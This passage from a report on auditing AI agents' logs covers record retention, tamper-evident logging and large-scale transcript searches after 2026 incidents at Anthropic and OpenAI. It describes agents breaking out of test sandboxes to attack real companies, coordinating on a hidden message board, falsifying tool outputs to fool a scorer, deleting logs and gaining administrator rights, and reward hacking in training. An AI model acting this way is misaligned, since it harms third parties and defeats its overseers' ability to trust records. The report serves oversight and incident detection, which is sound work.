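| Anthropic: earliest of the three break-ins found in July | 84–113 days | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Anthropic: malicious package on PyPI | Probably at least 44 days | Probably deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Anthropic: internal research model's break-in | Date not published | Uncertain | Kept | Kept |
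| OpenAI: first file on the package server | 91 days | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI: internet access through the server | 55 days | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI: package server compromised | 24 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI: break-ins at Modal's customer and Hugging Face | 11 days or less | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The age of the PyPI case is an estimate based on when the model became available. Anthropic runs these evaluations before it releases a model, and Claude Mythos 5 was on its list of available models from 9 June.

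If both companies had kept records for only 30 days, Anthropic would probably have found at most one of its four incidents. It might have found none and announced in good faith that its models had not broken into any systems. OpenAI would have kept the records of the Hugging Face break-in but lost those from the preceding spring, which covered the start of the message board. Its engineers could have seen that the agents were cooperating but not found out how the cooperation started.

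The January case shows how much a small delay can matter. Staff found it only in August. Under a six-month rule, every January record would have been deleted by 1 August. The obvious precaution is to suspend all deletion on the day an audit begins. If Anthropic had had such a rule and suspended deletion on 23 July, the records of a run from the last nine days of January would still have been available in August.

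A 12-month retention period would have preserved every event in the table. But Anthropic has run hacking evaluations since February 2025, and it would already have deleted about the first five months of logs, which were also worth searching.

Victims' own logs may be deleted before the developer contacts them. If Claude attacked a company in early April and the company kept logs for 90 days, its records of the attack would have been gone by 27 July, when Anthropic began contacting victims. The developer's transcript could then be the only detailed evidence of what the agent took.

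### The case for and against keeping records longer

The main reason to keep logs for a long time is that incidents may be discovered long after they begin, especially when an attack unfolds slowly. Some evidence also cannot be recreated. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the text an attacker uses to manipulate an agent may exist only briefly, before or during a run, so investigators may never see it unless the developer stored the full context.

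Privacy is the strongest argument against keeping logs for a long time, at least for customer traffic. People give agents medical questions, legal documents and source code, and EU data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. Keeping logs in case someone thinks of a new question next year is a weak purpose under that rule. It would also expose all customers to the risk of a leak, though most will never be involved in an incident.

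The privacy argument is much weaker for internal tests, since the scenarios are mostly fictional, but it still applies. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. A transcript of such a run can contain the victim's data, which anyone who stole the developer's archive would also get.

Stored records also create legal risk. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep as few records as possible, including records of its own agents' misconduct. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also cause an incident at a company that has a duty to report it, hoping the report will reveal trade secrets. They propose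 deciding separately what a company stores and what it discloses.

The cost of archiving logs is harder to judge for AI developers, who do not publish it. It was a serious problem for federal agencies, according to OMB and Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, though Elastic sells log software. Cold storage is cheaper but slower to retrieve from, a delay that an audit lasting days can usually tolerate.

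Ezell and colleagues suggest two compromises. The first is a default retention period that the developer extends if an incident needs further investigation. This doesn't help with the unnoticed incidents a retrospective audit looks for, because their records expire on schedule unless someone flags them. The second, which suits such an audit better, is to keep logs longer wherever agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account, even if nobody has reported anything. By that standard, hacking evaluations would be among the first candidates for longer retention.

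Another compromise is to delete the text but keep metadata such as times, identifiers, tools used and network destinations. A year of destination addresses would have been enough to discover that a supposedly sealed test had reached the internet, but not to tell a break-in from a software update. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a list of the sites an agent visited for someone may reveal that the person is ill or looking for a job.

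A developer could instead have an AI model write a summary of each run that leaves out personal details, and then delete the original. Summaries take up little space and are easy to search, but they preserve only what seemed important at the time. A summary of the invented run in the first section might well read "logged in to the practice server, did not find the flag". It would repeat the mistake in the agent's reasoning, and there would be no original log to check it against.

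Another option is to keep the full text but restrict who can read it. Under Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. This protects customers from curious staff and, to some extent, from thieves, but a court could still order the company to hand over the text. For internal evaluations, which contain few customer secrets, the best of these options seems to be keeping the full text for at least a year with restricted access. For customer traffic, keeping metadata longer is easier to justify than keeping everything people write longer.

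## Whether the records are complete and unaltered

Records that a company has kept for a year can still mislead an auditor if parts of them are missing or false. An archive is complete if it holds a record of every relevant action, and it has integrity if those records are accurate. In the invented run in the first section, the archive would be incomplete if the line about the login were lost, and it would lack integrity if that line gave the practice server's address instead of the real one.

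The best evidence on both questions comes from the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the data they received and estimates how much was missing.

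### How the investigators tested for completeness

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on what the company gave them. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domains or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. Searching this way is a natural start, but it favours transcripts that match what the company already knows about the attack.

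To find out how much this set covered, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found transcripts for only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Because such searches miss some transcripts that are in the set, OpenAI put the true share at roughly 30%, which means about 70% of the relevant activity was missing.

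For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search. It looked for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the board's folder followed by "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. Of the 1,196 transcripts it found, 1,074 came from the internal research model behind most of the attack and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. These partly overlapped with the earlier set, and the investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

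They repeated the test on the larger set with 100 random messages. For 93 of them, the AI agents doing the search found the exact action that wrote the message. For six more they found only the likely author, and they could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts have pieces missing.

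With a sample of only 100, finding 93 actions is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on when the agents' environments had been reset, put the loss from resets at 3–4%, which is consistent with that range.

A more serious limitation is that the test covers only agents that wrote to the board, and the search that produced the 1,196 transcripts also relied on the board. Both would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, and the investigators would have its transcript only if OpenAI's first search had caught it.

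### What was missing

Some activity is missing from the transcripts because containers, the isolated software environments in which agents work, were reset. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript, but messages already on the board survived. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from these erased periods. The same agent sent both, and it remarked in its chain of thought on seeing messages it did not remember sending.

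Other transcripts stop too early. Three sampled messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their author's transcript ends. A background program posted the latest of these, so the agent itself may already have finished, but METR thinks it more likely that the end of the transcript is missing.

The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run, with no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. Known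 times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger in the stretches where agents rarely saw a clock. The estimates are good enough to reconstruct a week of events, but they could put two agents' actions in the wrong order when they were seconds apart.

Agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board did not cover. They used other parts of the package server, shared files through an outside service and passed data through Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server. METR's understanding is consistent with that figure, but METR did not check it carefully.

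OpenAI also attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no independent way to rule it out. Their agreed period ended on 13 July, so they did not examine the agents' deeper break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

### Falsified tool outputs

On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had deliberately falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, or to replace a command's real output with text of their own. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified outputs.

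The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check. Agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed a certain word and then paused immediately returned a different word. The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher than 96, because the search missed several cases the investigators knew about from other evidence.

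It is harder to say whether larger falsifications escaped notice. METR argues that these tests are far from tampering that erases all evidence of itself, and that anyone who had progressed from one to the other would probably have left intermediate cases behind. The investigators looked for such cases and found none. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that an intermediate case would have been recognised, and the AI agents that did most of the reading were often unreliable.

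The falsifications were easier to detect because the agents had to set them up first, and those steps remained visible in the transcripts. The agents also wrote openly in their chain of thought about what they were doing, and a search for attempts to manipulate the chain of thought found none. An auditor who had only the commands and outputs would have found the falsifications much harder to detect.

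Agents also tried to edit their transcripts. Many changed or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate system recorded those. The investigators saw no successful edits to those transcripts up to 13 July, but they could not rule them out, particularly after that date, when agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems.

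### Whether OpenAI's account can also be true

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that models had tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs during training and evaluation, but said that no attempt it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The investigators, however, found falsified outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given them.

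The two accounts disagree about the monitors but are compatible about the graders. No grader in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym read the transcripts to see how an agent had obtained its flag, so a false output in a transcript could not have affected the grading.

The monitors may have read a different record that was not falsified. OpenAI's report does not specify which logs it refers to. METR guesses that a scoring model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like those the investigators received. The monitors may have read similar transcripts, though METR did not say so.

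OpenAI may instead have meant only that nobody altered a log after it was written. A log that stores a false output is unaltered in that sense, and METR also found no successful edits to existing logs. Both accounts would then be true, but OpenAI's assurance would cover much less than most readers would assume. It's less likely that OpenAI had not seen the falsified outputs, because METR sent it a draft with the new findings on 19 August, a week before publication.

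The two accounts can both be true unless the monitors read the same transcripts and OpenAI meant that those transcripts were accurate. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what its monitors logged for one of the 96 runs.

### Records outside the agent's reach

The most direct defence is for a system outside the agent's control to write the record. Most agent software does not work this way. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. In all 16, only the harness (another name for the scaffolding) writes the record.

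Such records can be incomplete even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had dropped replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model, either for this reason or for one other. The remaining record looks orderly, so a reader has no reason to suspect a gap.

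A second log, kept outside the harness, revealed the gaps. It recorded what passed between the harness and the model and which programs ran. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing this log with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered records. On a different set of 115 altered records, panels of three readers who had only the harness's record recognised 37% as altered, and they wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

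These were short programming tasks, and the agents weren't attacking the second log. OpenAI's agents broke out of their containers into the virtual machine around them. A log on that machine would have been outside the harness but still within the agents' reach. To be safe from such agents, the log has to be on a separate system that the agent's machine can send entries to but has no other rights on. Even then, the log contains only the data that passes through the point where it is recorded. If only the text going to the model is recorded, a falsified output will appear in the log just as it does in the transcript.

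Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted, often for a fixed period. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when a company runs its own append-only log, anyone who relies on the log still has to trust the company. An administrator, or an agent that has stolen an administrator's credentials, might be able to switch the protection off. Append-only storage also can't show that an entry was true when it arrived, or that every entry was sent.

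### Hash chains

A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash. The three-entry chain below uses a toy rule: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number of letters in the entry and keep the last two digits.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
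|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opened file | 00 | 7 × 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | copied customer list | 10 | 7 × 10 + 18 = 88 | 88 |
| 3 | closed file | 88 | 7 × 88 + 10 = 626 | 26 |

Suppose someone changes the second entry to "copied test data", which has 14 letters. Its hash should now be 84, but the log still has 88. If the forger corrects that too, the third entry's hash should be 98, but the log still has 26. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, since the third refers to a hash that no longer exists.

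The forger can still recalculate every hash from the change onwards. The new chain, ending in 98, is perfectly consistent. Only someone who had noted the old final hash, 26, in a place the forger could not reach would know that the log had changed. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents are allowed to do, therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage. It uses SHA-256, a standard hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. (The toy rule would miss any edit that kept the number of letters the same.)

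This design also eases the conflict between long retention and privacy. The hashes are computed from a fingerprint of each text instead of the text, so a company can erase old text and still verify the chain. An auditor would then know that an action took place and whether the system allowed it, but couldn't read the details.

The underlying idea is much older than AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, cites a 1997 report by Bellare and Yee on "forward integrity", the property that an intruder who takes over a machine cannot secretly rewrite entries logged before the takeover. This would be useful against agents that gain administrator rights partway through a run.

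A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28. The falsified outputs in OpenAI's transcripts would have passed too, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that a chain can't prove completeness either. In one possible history, an agent sends three permitted emails and logs them all. In another, it also sends a forbidden fourth email and leaves it out of the log. The log, including its hashes and signatures, is identical in both cases. Any method that uses only this log must give the same result for both histories, so it can never safely conclude that the agent sent no forbidden email.

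### Comparing independent records

The mail server's records would distinguish the two histories, because they would show a fourth email if the agent had sent one. Cross-checking means comparing the agent's transcript with a record that another system wrote. An action that appears only in the server's log suggests that the transcript left it out, and an action that appears only in the transcript suggests that it was invented.

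When two records disagree, an auditor still has to find out why. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's signed log shows three emails, but the mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have been using the account. Zhao and colleagues call the case "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. They treat a lost log the same way, because a permission missing from a damaged archive may still have been given. In a retrospective audit, runs with missing records therefore belong in a separate count from both clean runs and incidents.

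The Hugging Face case shows why independent records are useful. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in by comparing its findings with Hugging Face's, because both included the same account on an outside storage service. OpenAI's agents could have falsified their own transcripts without changing what Hugging Face had recorded. The investigators' test with 100 messages also relied on an independent record, since the board kept messages that resets had erased from the transcripts.

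Cross-checking fails if the agent can alter both records. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had obtained administrator rights on machines that ran the package server. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board in any important way, because it saw only failed attempts to delete messages and little reason for them to try. But it had no transcripts from 19 July and could not check. Cross-checking also misses actions that neither system records. For example, a network log would expose a hidden connection to the internet, but not a false output that an agent produced entirely on its own machine.

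Proving that an incident happened therefore takes much less evidence than proving that none did. One authentic record of a break-in refutes a company's claim that its agents never left the sandbox. To support that claim, the company needs records from every route the agents could have used to leave, kept outside the agents' control. Anthropic's transcripts established the four break-ins it found, but they cannot by themselves rule out others.

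## Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

Anthropic found its four break-ins through searches it ran between July and September 2026. The largest search covered about 481 million transcripts. Someone reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need about 915 years to read them all, so software has to filter out almost all of them before a person reads any.

### The steps of a search

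A search starts with a question and a population, the set of records that could contain the answer. If the question is whether agents reached the internet from sealed tests, the population is the records of every test that should have been sealed, whichever team or outside partner ran it. Compiling the list of tests from the systems that launch runs or account for computing time is safer than relying on staff memory, because a batch that everyone has forgotten has probably never been checked.

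The auditor then chooses indicators, which are features more common in records that contain an incident. A good indicator for the filter appears in nearly every incident, even if it also appears in many harmless records.

Next, the filter checks every record for the indicators, an AI model reviews the flagged records, and people verify what the model reports. To verify a break-in, they might read the surrounding actions, look up who owns the address and compare the transcript with the network log. A real incident may show that the population was too small or the indicators too narrow, so they use it to widen the search.

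Here is how a simple filter would treat five invented transcripts from the sandbox in the first section, where every machine's address begins with 10. The filter flags any transcript that contains a web address or a numerical address that doesn't begin with 10.

| What the transcript contains | Filter | Closer review | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login to 203.0.113.40 and a list of customer tables | Flagged | Kept | Incident |
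| A program with a web address in its licence notice | Flagged | Dismissed | Harmless |
| A request to a news website that timed out | Flagged | Dismissed | Harmless |
| A spreadsheet task with no addresses | Not flagged | Not read | Harmless |
| A command to copy all files from "backup-server", a stranger's machine | Not flagged | Not read | Incident |

The filter misses the last incident because the transcript includes the machine's name but not its address. The reviewer never receives that transcript, so a better reviewer would make no difference. Running the same filter over the network log would help, because that log records the address of every connection.

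### Anthropic's three searches

In July Anthropic checked whether Claude, like OpenAI's models, had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. It searched only hacking evaluations in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, a total of 141,006 runs. Six runs contained break-ins. In four of them Claude attacked the same organisation, and the other two were separate incidents. All six used test environments from Irregular, an outside partner that worked with Anthropic on the review.

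In September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an agentic search to find the incidents, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In an agentic search, an AI agent receives a question and access to an archive, and decides what to open. Anthropic's earlier announcement said it had found the incidents after "reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs", which readers could easily take to mean that every transcript had been read.

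This search missed the set of transcripts that contained the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has not published the size of that set or explained how it scanned those transcripts in August.

The company then expanded its search to a set of transcripts about 3,400 times as large as the one in July. The new set included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subagents. Including work unrelated to hacking made sense because someone can leave an internet connection open by mistake in any kind of test.

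Anthropic searched these transcripts in two stages. A filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those.

| | July | August | Results published 9 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 141,006 hacking-evaluation runs | An overlooked set, size not published | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds |
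| Method | Agentic search | Scan, details not published | Filter, then review by Claude |
| Flagged for closer review | Not published | Not published | 9.2 million |
| Result | Three incidents in six runs | One more incident, in one run | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

The wide scan found all four known incidents again. This was a useful but easy check, since Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the scan. The scan was valuable mainly because it found nothing else as serious in so many transcripts.

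That result depends on what the filter looked for. An agent can do serious harm without using the internet, for example by taking over an internal server, and the transcript might then contain no public address. OpenAI's agents left their first messages for one another on an internal package server. A filter for signs of internet access might well have missed those runs, so Anthropic's result is strong evidence about break-ins over the internet and much weaker evidence about other kinds of incident. The search also covered "many" of the evaluations unrelated to hacking, but not all.

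### Agentic and exhaustive search

An exhaustive scan applies the same check to every record on a list. In an agentic search, an agent chooses what to open next based on what it has already found. Suppose an archive has 40 folders, 38 with "cyber" in their names and two named after a partner's project. An agent looking for hacking tests searches for "cyber", finds 38 folders and starts opening transcripts that mention outside addresses. After finding three break-ins with the same cause, it concentrates on tests where that cause is present, then writes its report. It may have opened only 2% of the transcripts, and its search missed the other two folders entirely.

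Because an agent can choose its next step, it can cope with unfamiliar file formats, follow a stolen password from one transcript to the next, and change its approach based on what it finds. A fixed program can't do this, but it can report at the end that it checked all 141,006 transcripts on the list. An agentic search can't give that assurance unless the software also logs which records the agent opened, so that someone can compare them with the full list.

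Anthropic blames the agentic search for the transcripts it missed in July but does not explain how the mistake happened. The January run was not among the 141,006 runs, so Anthropic could have found it only with a complete list of tests that might have had internet access, or with a scan wide enough not to need such a list, like the one in September.

Starting with an agentic search was still reasonable. It found three incidents within two days, and a slower scan would have left the victims uninformed for longer. But an agentic search is better at showing that incidents exist than at counting them, and Anthropic published its count of three before it had run an exhaustive scan.

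### False alarms

The filter flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. That was still far too many for people to read. Almost all of them were harmless, since only seven of the runs belonged to the four incidents.

If Claude had wrongly reported just 0.1% of the harmless runs when reviewing the 9.2 million runs, it would have produced about 9,200 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about 1,530 hours, or 38 working weeks. Even if Claude had also recognised all seven harmful runs, fewer than one in a thousand of its reports would have been correct.

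To keep false alarms to 100, the reviewer could wrongly flag no more than one harmless transcript in 92,000. A single reading by a model may not be that accurate, so an auditor could have a stronger model reread the flagged transcripts. Anthropic has not published how many transcripts Claude flagged or how many of them people reviewed.

Auditors can also reduce false alarms by asking a narrower question. Asking whether the agent did anything wrong tends to produce a report on every small breach of the rules. Asking whether it logged in to a machine outside the sandbox will produce far fewer reports, but will also miss an agent that published malware without logging in to anything. A large audit may therefore need several narrow questions, each with its own reviewer instructions.

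### What a search costs

METR estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid credit for using a developer's models), which OpenAI provided free. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, so the cost was roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's filter flagged would cost about $2.8 billion, and reviewing all 481 million about $144 billion.

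These transcripts were unusually expensive to review. Many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The $400,000 also paid for far more than reading each transcript once, because the investigators had AI agents trace messages to their senders, reconstruct times and classify what the agents in the transcripts were doing. A search needs this kind of work only for the few transcripts that probably contain an incident.

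OpenAI's own investigation shows how cheap the early stages can be. By early August the company had used AI models to scan more than 7 billion logs, which took 3 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour's work by one of the chips that run AI models). *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three infrastructure experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, with about $7 million a safe estimate. Each log therefore took about one and a half seconds of chip time and, at $7 million, cost about a tenth of a cent. That is about 300,000 times less than METR's $300, though the comparison is rough because a log may be much shorter than a transcript.

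The table below shows how a search could divide its budget. The counts for the two largest stages come from Anthropic, and the price of a deep review comes from METR. The other figures are invented.

| Stage | Transcripts | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 481 million | $0.0001 | $48,100 |
| One reading by an AI model | 9.2 million | $0.05 | $460,000 |
| Second reading by a stronger model | 9,200 | $5 | $46,000 |
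| Deep review | 100 | $300 | $30,000 |
| Total | | | $584,100 |

Skipping the second reading would send all 9,200 reports to deep review, which would cost $2.76 million and raise the total to about $3.3 million. Without the text filter, the model would have to read all 481 million transcripts, which would cost about $24 million at five cents each.

Tiers also save time. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million. If the average transcript in Anthropic's scan had 50,000 tokens (another invented figure), reading the 9.2 million flagged ones at the higher rate would take about 19 hours. Reading all 481 million would take about 42 days, and any victims would probably remain unaware during that time.

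Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that he was "not really sure" why a leading developer would not constantly monitor its agents' logs. Cost is a weak excuse for skipping the cheap stages, though it is a better reason not to review everything in depth. An investigation may also use computing time that would otherwise go to research. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, said at the Black Hat conference that the company was deliberately slowing down research to improve security.

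### What an indicator leaves out

The stages that use little compute work only if the auditor knows what to look for. For example, METR's investigators examined the package server on which OpenAI's agents had left messages. The relevant part of the server held about 20 million files and folders. Because agents began their messages with "zz", the investigators could narrow the search to the 1.2 million entries that started with those letters. Most of these were fragments of larger files, and reassembling them produced about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

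METR also worked with an OpenAI researcher to check the 18.8 million entries that the "zz" filter had discarded, and concluded that they were not deliberate communication. From a random sample, METR estimated that more than 90% of them came from agents trying to cheat on hacking tasks, for example by using the server to reach web pages they should not have been able to see. The filter therefore worked for finding deliberate communication, but an auditor who used it to find all misuse of the server would have discarded most of the evidence.

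Even a good indicator can miss records if the search applies it too narrowly. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts for the investigators using a list of clues that included the board's folder name followed by "zz". The later search for that text alone found 1,196. The first search would have found at least as many if it had covered the same records and kept every transcript that matched any clue, so it probably covered fewer records or required more than one clue to match. An auditor therefore needs to note which indicators a search used, how it combined them, and which records it covered.

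### Discovery without a fixed target

Open-ended discovery searches for problems that nobody has thought to describe. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) presents a version that OpenAI applied to past ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed it to use their data. The method uses people's reactions as a clue. If a user becomes frustrated, upset or discouraged, something the model did may be the cause, even if the user doesn't realise it.

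First, AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, without a predefined list of faults, and describe any they find, with quotations as evidence. Finally, AI models group the reports into themes so that staff can see which problems recur.

In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether to remove only some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, and the user reported losing all their data. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and deliver a result later, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. A filter for dangerous commands might have caught the macro but would have missed the false promises, which involved no command.

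Sheahan also reports a check in which the judges detected known differences between OpenAI's models, such as GPT-5's tone being less colloquial than GPT-4o's. The judges had only the conversation text and were not told which differences to expect.

However, a worsening mood is only a weak clue. Conversations that showed one were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Suppose 10% of conversations show a worsening mood, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the judges would examine 10,000 containing 200 violations and never see the other 900 violations. Even perfect judges would find only 18% of the violations. That may be enough to discover a new kind of problem, but not nearly enough to find every case.

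The method also needs a person who reacts. When an agent attacks a stranger's server during an automated test, no user is present and the stranger is not part of the conversation. But the transcript may still record a change in the agent's environment. When Hugging Face locked OpenAI's agents out on 13 July, some of them wrote in their chains of thought that their credentials had stopped working, and one guessed that the service was down for maintenance. An auditor could search for moments when an agent suddenly loses access, without knowing in advance which company it had attacked. Nobody appears to have tested how well this would work, and most of the results would probably come from ordinary expired passwords.

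### Threat hunting and old logs

Security teams have long faced the same problem with human intruders. In threat hunting, an analyst searches for signs of an intrusion that has set off no alarm. The analyst starts with a hypothesis, such as "someone has stolen an administrator's password", and works out what evidence the theft would leave, perhaps a login at an unusual hour from a new IP address. This method is broader than looking for one known attack but more focused than asking a model to report anything odd.

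The 2026 incidents suggest the hypothesis that AI agents are more likely to cross a boundary when they cannot complete their task in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its ExploitGym evaluation had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they worked.

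Anthropic's incidents fit the same pattern. In at least three of the four, the model had trouble reaching the target it was supposed to attack. An auditor with a limited budget could start with long runs on tasks that no model has solved or whose target was offline. This search needs only the results sheet and the length of each run, so it can find incidents even when the transcripts contain none of the expected words. It would miss incidents on tasks that were solvable but easier to cheat on.

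When investigators publish a new attack signature, security teams at other organisations can also check their own months-old logs for it. A signature is a pattern that identifies a known attack, such as the address of a server that the attacker controls. After security companies exposed the SolarWinds intrusions in December 2020, for example, organisations searched old network logs for the web domain that the malicious software had contacted.

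Anthropic did something similar in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records for internet access from tests that should not have had it. The two cases shared this general sign. A search for the package server flaw that OpenAI's agents had used would have found nothing, because Claude had not needed such a flaw to get out.

An AI developer could make such searches routine. It would derive an indicator from each newly discovered incident, its own or another company's, and a program would search all stored transcripts for it. To avoid rereading hundreds of millions of transcripts each time, the developer could build an index of the addresses, commands and file names in each one. A search for a known address might then take seconds. A model would still need to read the text to find behaviour that can't be identified by searching for specific terms, such as an agent misleading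 a colleague.

### Searches that measure frequency

A random sample is often enough when a search aims to measure how common a behaviour is rather than to find every case. If an agent breaks a certain rule in 1% of runs, a random sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate between 0.8% and 1.2%. But a sample of that size would almost certainly miss rare break-ins. If 10,000 transcripts were drawn at random from Anthropic's 481 million, the chance of including any of the seven known runs would be about 1 in 6,900. Before July, Anthropic generally relied on sample reviews for its evaluations, so it was much more likely to catch common faults than rare ones.

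OpenAI measured how often certain behaviors occurred to learn how the models behind the Hugging Face break-in had developed. It reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of past runs. Many came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the model also became more likely to probe and exploit the systems around it.

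One agent's task was to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time there. In cases like this the model received a reward, which made it more likely to try such methods again. The measured increase is more believable because such training would be expected to cause it.

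The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Counting only the total would have missed this increase. In a hypothetical case, agents might send 100 unauthorised messages per million runs throughout training, while the number that share data rises from 2 to 20.

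Trends like these are reliable only if the search is equally good at finding the behaviour throughout training. Suppose the true rate of probing is always 1%, but the search finds 40% of cases early on and 80% later because the model describes its methods more openly. The measured rate would double from 0.4% to 0.8%. A retrospective review can apply one search to all the old records, which at least rules out a change of search method as the cause of a trend. OpenAI says hindsight improved its recall for this kind of behaviour, but it gives no figure.

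These rates also depend on the population searched. Anthropic searched its training records for episodes (single attempts at a task) in which a model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It found this in about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's episodes. Most cases came from a small group of tasks that involved using a computer or a website, and the rate for some of these tasks was about 0.65% early in training. Averaging over all training would have made the fault look negligible. Because the cases were concentrated, Anthropic could sample heavily from the affected groups of tasks and then weight the results by the number of episodes in each group.

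OpenAI has also searched its training records for cases where its staff had mistakenly let graders see a model's chain of thought. These graders, which are often AI models themselves, score the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. If they see the chain of thought and give lower scores for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide its reasoning while behaving no better. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when graders had seen the chain of thought, and ran it on earlier training runs. The system found that this had happened during the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of episodes for three of its models.

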